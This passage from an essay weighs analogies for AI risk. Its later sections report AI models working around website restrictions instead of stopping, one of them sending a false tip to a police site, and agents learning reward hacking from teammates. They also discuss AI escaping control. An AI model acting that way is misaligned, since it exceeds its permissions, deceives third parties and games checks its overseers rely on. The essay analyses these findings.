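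Experiments on AI itself are newer. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their opinions of AI before and after they read several pages of text. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, in wording that either did or did not make the software sound human. The human-sounding version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on job losses, safety tests and loss of control. With both technologies combined, the results for 12 outcomes favoured the conclusion that the wording made no difference, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

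Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a warning that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI. No group read the same articles without the nuclear comparison, so it is unclear whether the comparison contributed to these changes. A more informative study would give everyone the same facts about AI and vary only whether the text compares it to a car, a tank or a nuclear weapon.

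People's opinions of AI can also shape the metaphors they choose. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects the metaphors people use for AI, on the theory that these reveal attitudes they find hard to put into words. If so, some people who call AI a weapon were already afraid of it, and the metaphor reflects their fear more than it causes it.

### Whether analogies can improve a forecast

Nobody knows the right policy for Addison, so the crime experiments can't show whether a metaphor made people's answers better or worse. In 2007, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong ran a test whose answers could be checked. They asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing.

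Other experts followed a procedure that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies. Each expert listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and noted which possible outcome it matched. An administrator derived the forecast from these answers by a fixed rule, so the experts could not steer it towards the result they preferred. This raised accuracy to 46%. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of something like the closest one.

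This is the best evidence that analogies can be useful, and it suggests which habits help. The experts had to look for several cases and record how each one ended before anyone drew a conclusion. People who compare AI to a bomb seldom do either. However, the experts who could name several analogies from experience may have known more, so the 60% figure doesn't show that listing more cases would help a novice.

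It is also unclear how far the result extends to AI. Disputes between governments, or between employers and unions, have happened many times, and Green and Armstrong could list a few possible outcomes. Nobody has direct experience of anything close to a highly capable AI that escapes human control, and a list of possible outcomes might leave out the one that happens. Even for the familiar disputes, the structured forecasts were wrong more often than right.

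### What analogies do in law and policy

An analogy can be poor evidence and still matter a great deal if officials act on it. In *AI is Like…*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, Matthijs Maas surveys 55 analogies and traces the influence of analogies from a technology's invention through to the courts. In the early 2000s, calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its electric car. Early debates about nanotechnology relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops. The US military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea and air, which Maas links to the creation of US Cyber Command.

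Lawyers depend on analogies more than most people, because extending an old rule is often easier than writing a new one. In copyright suits against the makers of image generators, the artists' side called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Opponents compared a generator to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests that the training is lawful. Part of this dispute is factual, because researchers can examine what a model has stored.

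Comparisons can mislead experts too, as they have in debates over whether to publish AI research. In computer security, publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders, who can then repair the software. People who applied this to AI assumed that openness would also favour defenders there, but a new AI ability may exploit a weakness in society that no software update can fix, such as people's trust in a familiar voice.

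Maas also lists what each analogy draws attention to. Officials who see AI as a weapon think about terrorism and whether they can trace an attack. Those who see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons think about races between states and the spread of the technology. Comparing AI to the combustion engine draws attention to economic growth and inequality. Cars aren't on the list, and the closest entry is AI as a product, which draws attention to product safety law. Maas warns that people who use this framing can miss risks that arise while a model is in development.

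These cases show that analogies often accompany decisions, but rarely that they cause them. The US military may have liked the word "cyberspace" because it already wanted a cyber command. Avoiding analogies doesn't solve the problem either, because precise definitions can also go wrong. In the 1990s, American export rules set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for improvements in the technology. Maas therefore suggests asking which features a metaphor for AI hides, what else people could have compared AI to, and which institutions would gain authority if the metaphor caught on, instead of trying to find the correct metaphor.

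### Two findings from 2026

An analogy should count as evidence only if it helps people predict things, and two findings from late 2026 allow a rough test of the car, tank and bomb analogies. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a series of incidents in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

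In November Sumer Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which describes 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks.

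A matching comparison is easy to find once the result is known, so an analogy should be judged by what someone would have expected beforehand from knowing only about cars, tanks or nuclear weapons. Ordinary cars and tanks give no reason to expect the first finding. A car with a speed limiter, for example, doesn't look for a way around it. The locks on nuclear warheads exist to stop unauthorised people, and engineers don't have to plan for a warhead trying to open its own lock.

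The self-driving car is a better analogy. It plans a route to a destination and takes another when a road is closed, so one might expect other AI systems to treat obstacles in the same way. The company gives its car a map of the roads it may use, whereas an agent on the open web has nothing so complete. The comparison helps because it is based on how the systems work, which is also why it indicates what safeguard is missing.

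Old stories about wishes fit the first finding better than cars, tanks or nuclear weapons do. King Midas and the owner of the genie get exactly what they asked for, by means they would never have chosen. Barak disliked these metaphors because machine learning has well-understood ways to stop a system from pursuing a measure too far. He doubted that the problem would prove insurmountable. The October incidents don't refute him, but three years later a leading company had still not solved the problem.

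Nobody would have expected the second finding from studying cars, tanks or nuclear weapons. Robotaxis with the same software may all make the same mistake, but they don't pick up bad habits by watching one another. Nuclear weapons spread partly because states reacted to each other. Pakistan, which feared India, built a bomb after India had tested one, but nothing in Vaid's result suggests that the agents cheated out of fear. The closest match is office workers who start padding their expenses after a colleague gets away with it. Even that comparison is wrong in one detail, since most managers would expect the padding to stop spreading once they had visibly refused a claim.

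People who reasoned from how developers train agents had a better chance of predicting the first finding. If training rewards an agent for finishing its task and seldom penalises how it does so, the agent will probably learn to treat restrictions as obstacles. This is evidence against using cars, tanks or nuclear weapons to predict how agents behave, but not against using them for other purposes, such as using the bomb to illustrate how many people could die.

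### Causal models, tests and incident reports

A causal model breaks a hazard into steps that somebody can measure. Cheating among agents is a good example, because the study of epidemics offers a simple formula:

R = k × q

Suppose k other agents see each cheat, and each of them copies it with probability q. Each cheat then leads to R = kq new ones on average, so cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If we use 0.44 as a rough guess for q, R is 0.88 when two agents see each cheat and 1.32 when three do. On these figures, a company could stop the spread by showing each agent's work to fewer others.

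The estimate is crude, because an agent may have several cheating neighbours or cheat for reasons of its own. But it illustrates a good use for an analogy, since the comparison with an epidemic suggested the formula and the measured rate of copying supplied the evidence. The danger would have been much smaller if the rate had been 5%, even though the comparison would have been just as vivid.

Causal models also have weaknesses. They include only the steps somebody thought of, and their errors multiply. If an estimate is the product of four numbers and each is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high. A long chain of plausible steps can also seem more credible than it is, and Barnett makes much the same complaint about analogies.

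Direct tests can replace some of the guesses with measurements, as Vaid's experiments did. Vaid also registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to reinterpret an awkward result later, the way the neighbourhood watch result was. But researchers can only test for hazards they have imagined, and a model may behave differently during a test. Realistic tests can also do harm. Some of Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations, and the company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was sensible, but the company will now learn less about how its next models behave on the real web before customers use them.

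Incident reports describe events that really happened, but their main drawback is delay. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police complained that the company took two months to detect and report it. There are no reports of a hazard that has never occurred, though smaller incidents with the same cause can serve as a warning. For example, an agent that gets past a website's restriction may be showing the same tendency that would lead an agent to get past the controls meant to contain it.

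All three methods need somebody to think of the hazard first. Analogies are most useful at this step, because they take little effort to make and people with different backgrounds will suggest different ones. A developer could ask an epidemiologist, an auditor and an army officer to each write down, before the test, what might go wrong in a team of a thousand agents. One experiment could then check whether cheating depends on how many agents see one another's work, as the epidemiologist might expect, and whether a few visible refusals stop it, as the auditor might expect.

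This works less well for a catastrophe that has no smaller version to test. A developer can measure whether agents copy a cheat, but cannot safely let a highly capable AI escape to see what it would do. Then people have only partial measurements, causal reasoning and some weak comparisons, and much of their disagreement will be about how much to give up to protect against something that may never happen.
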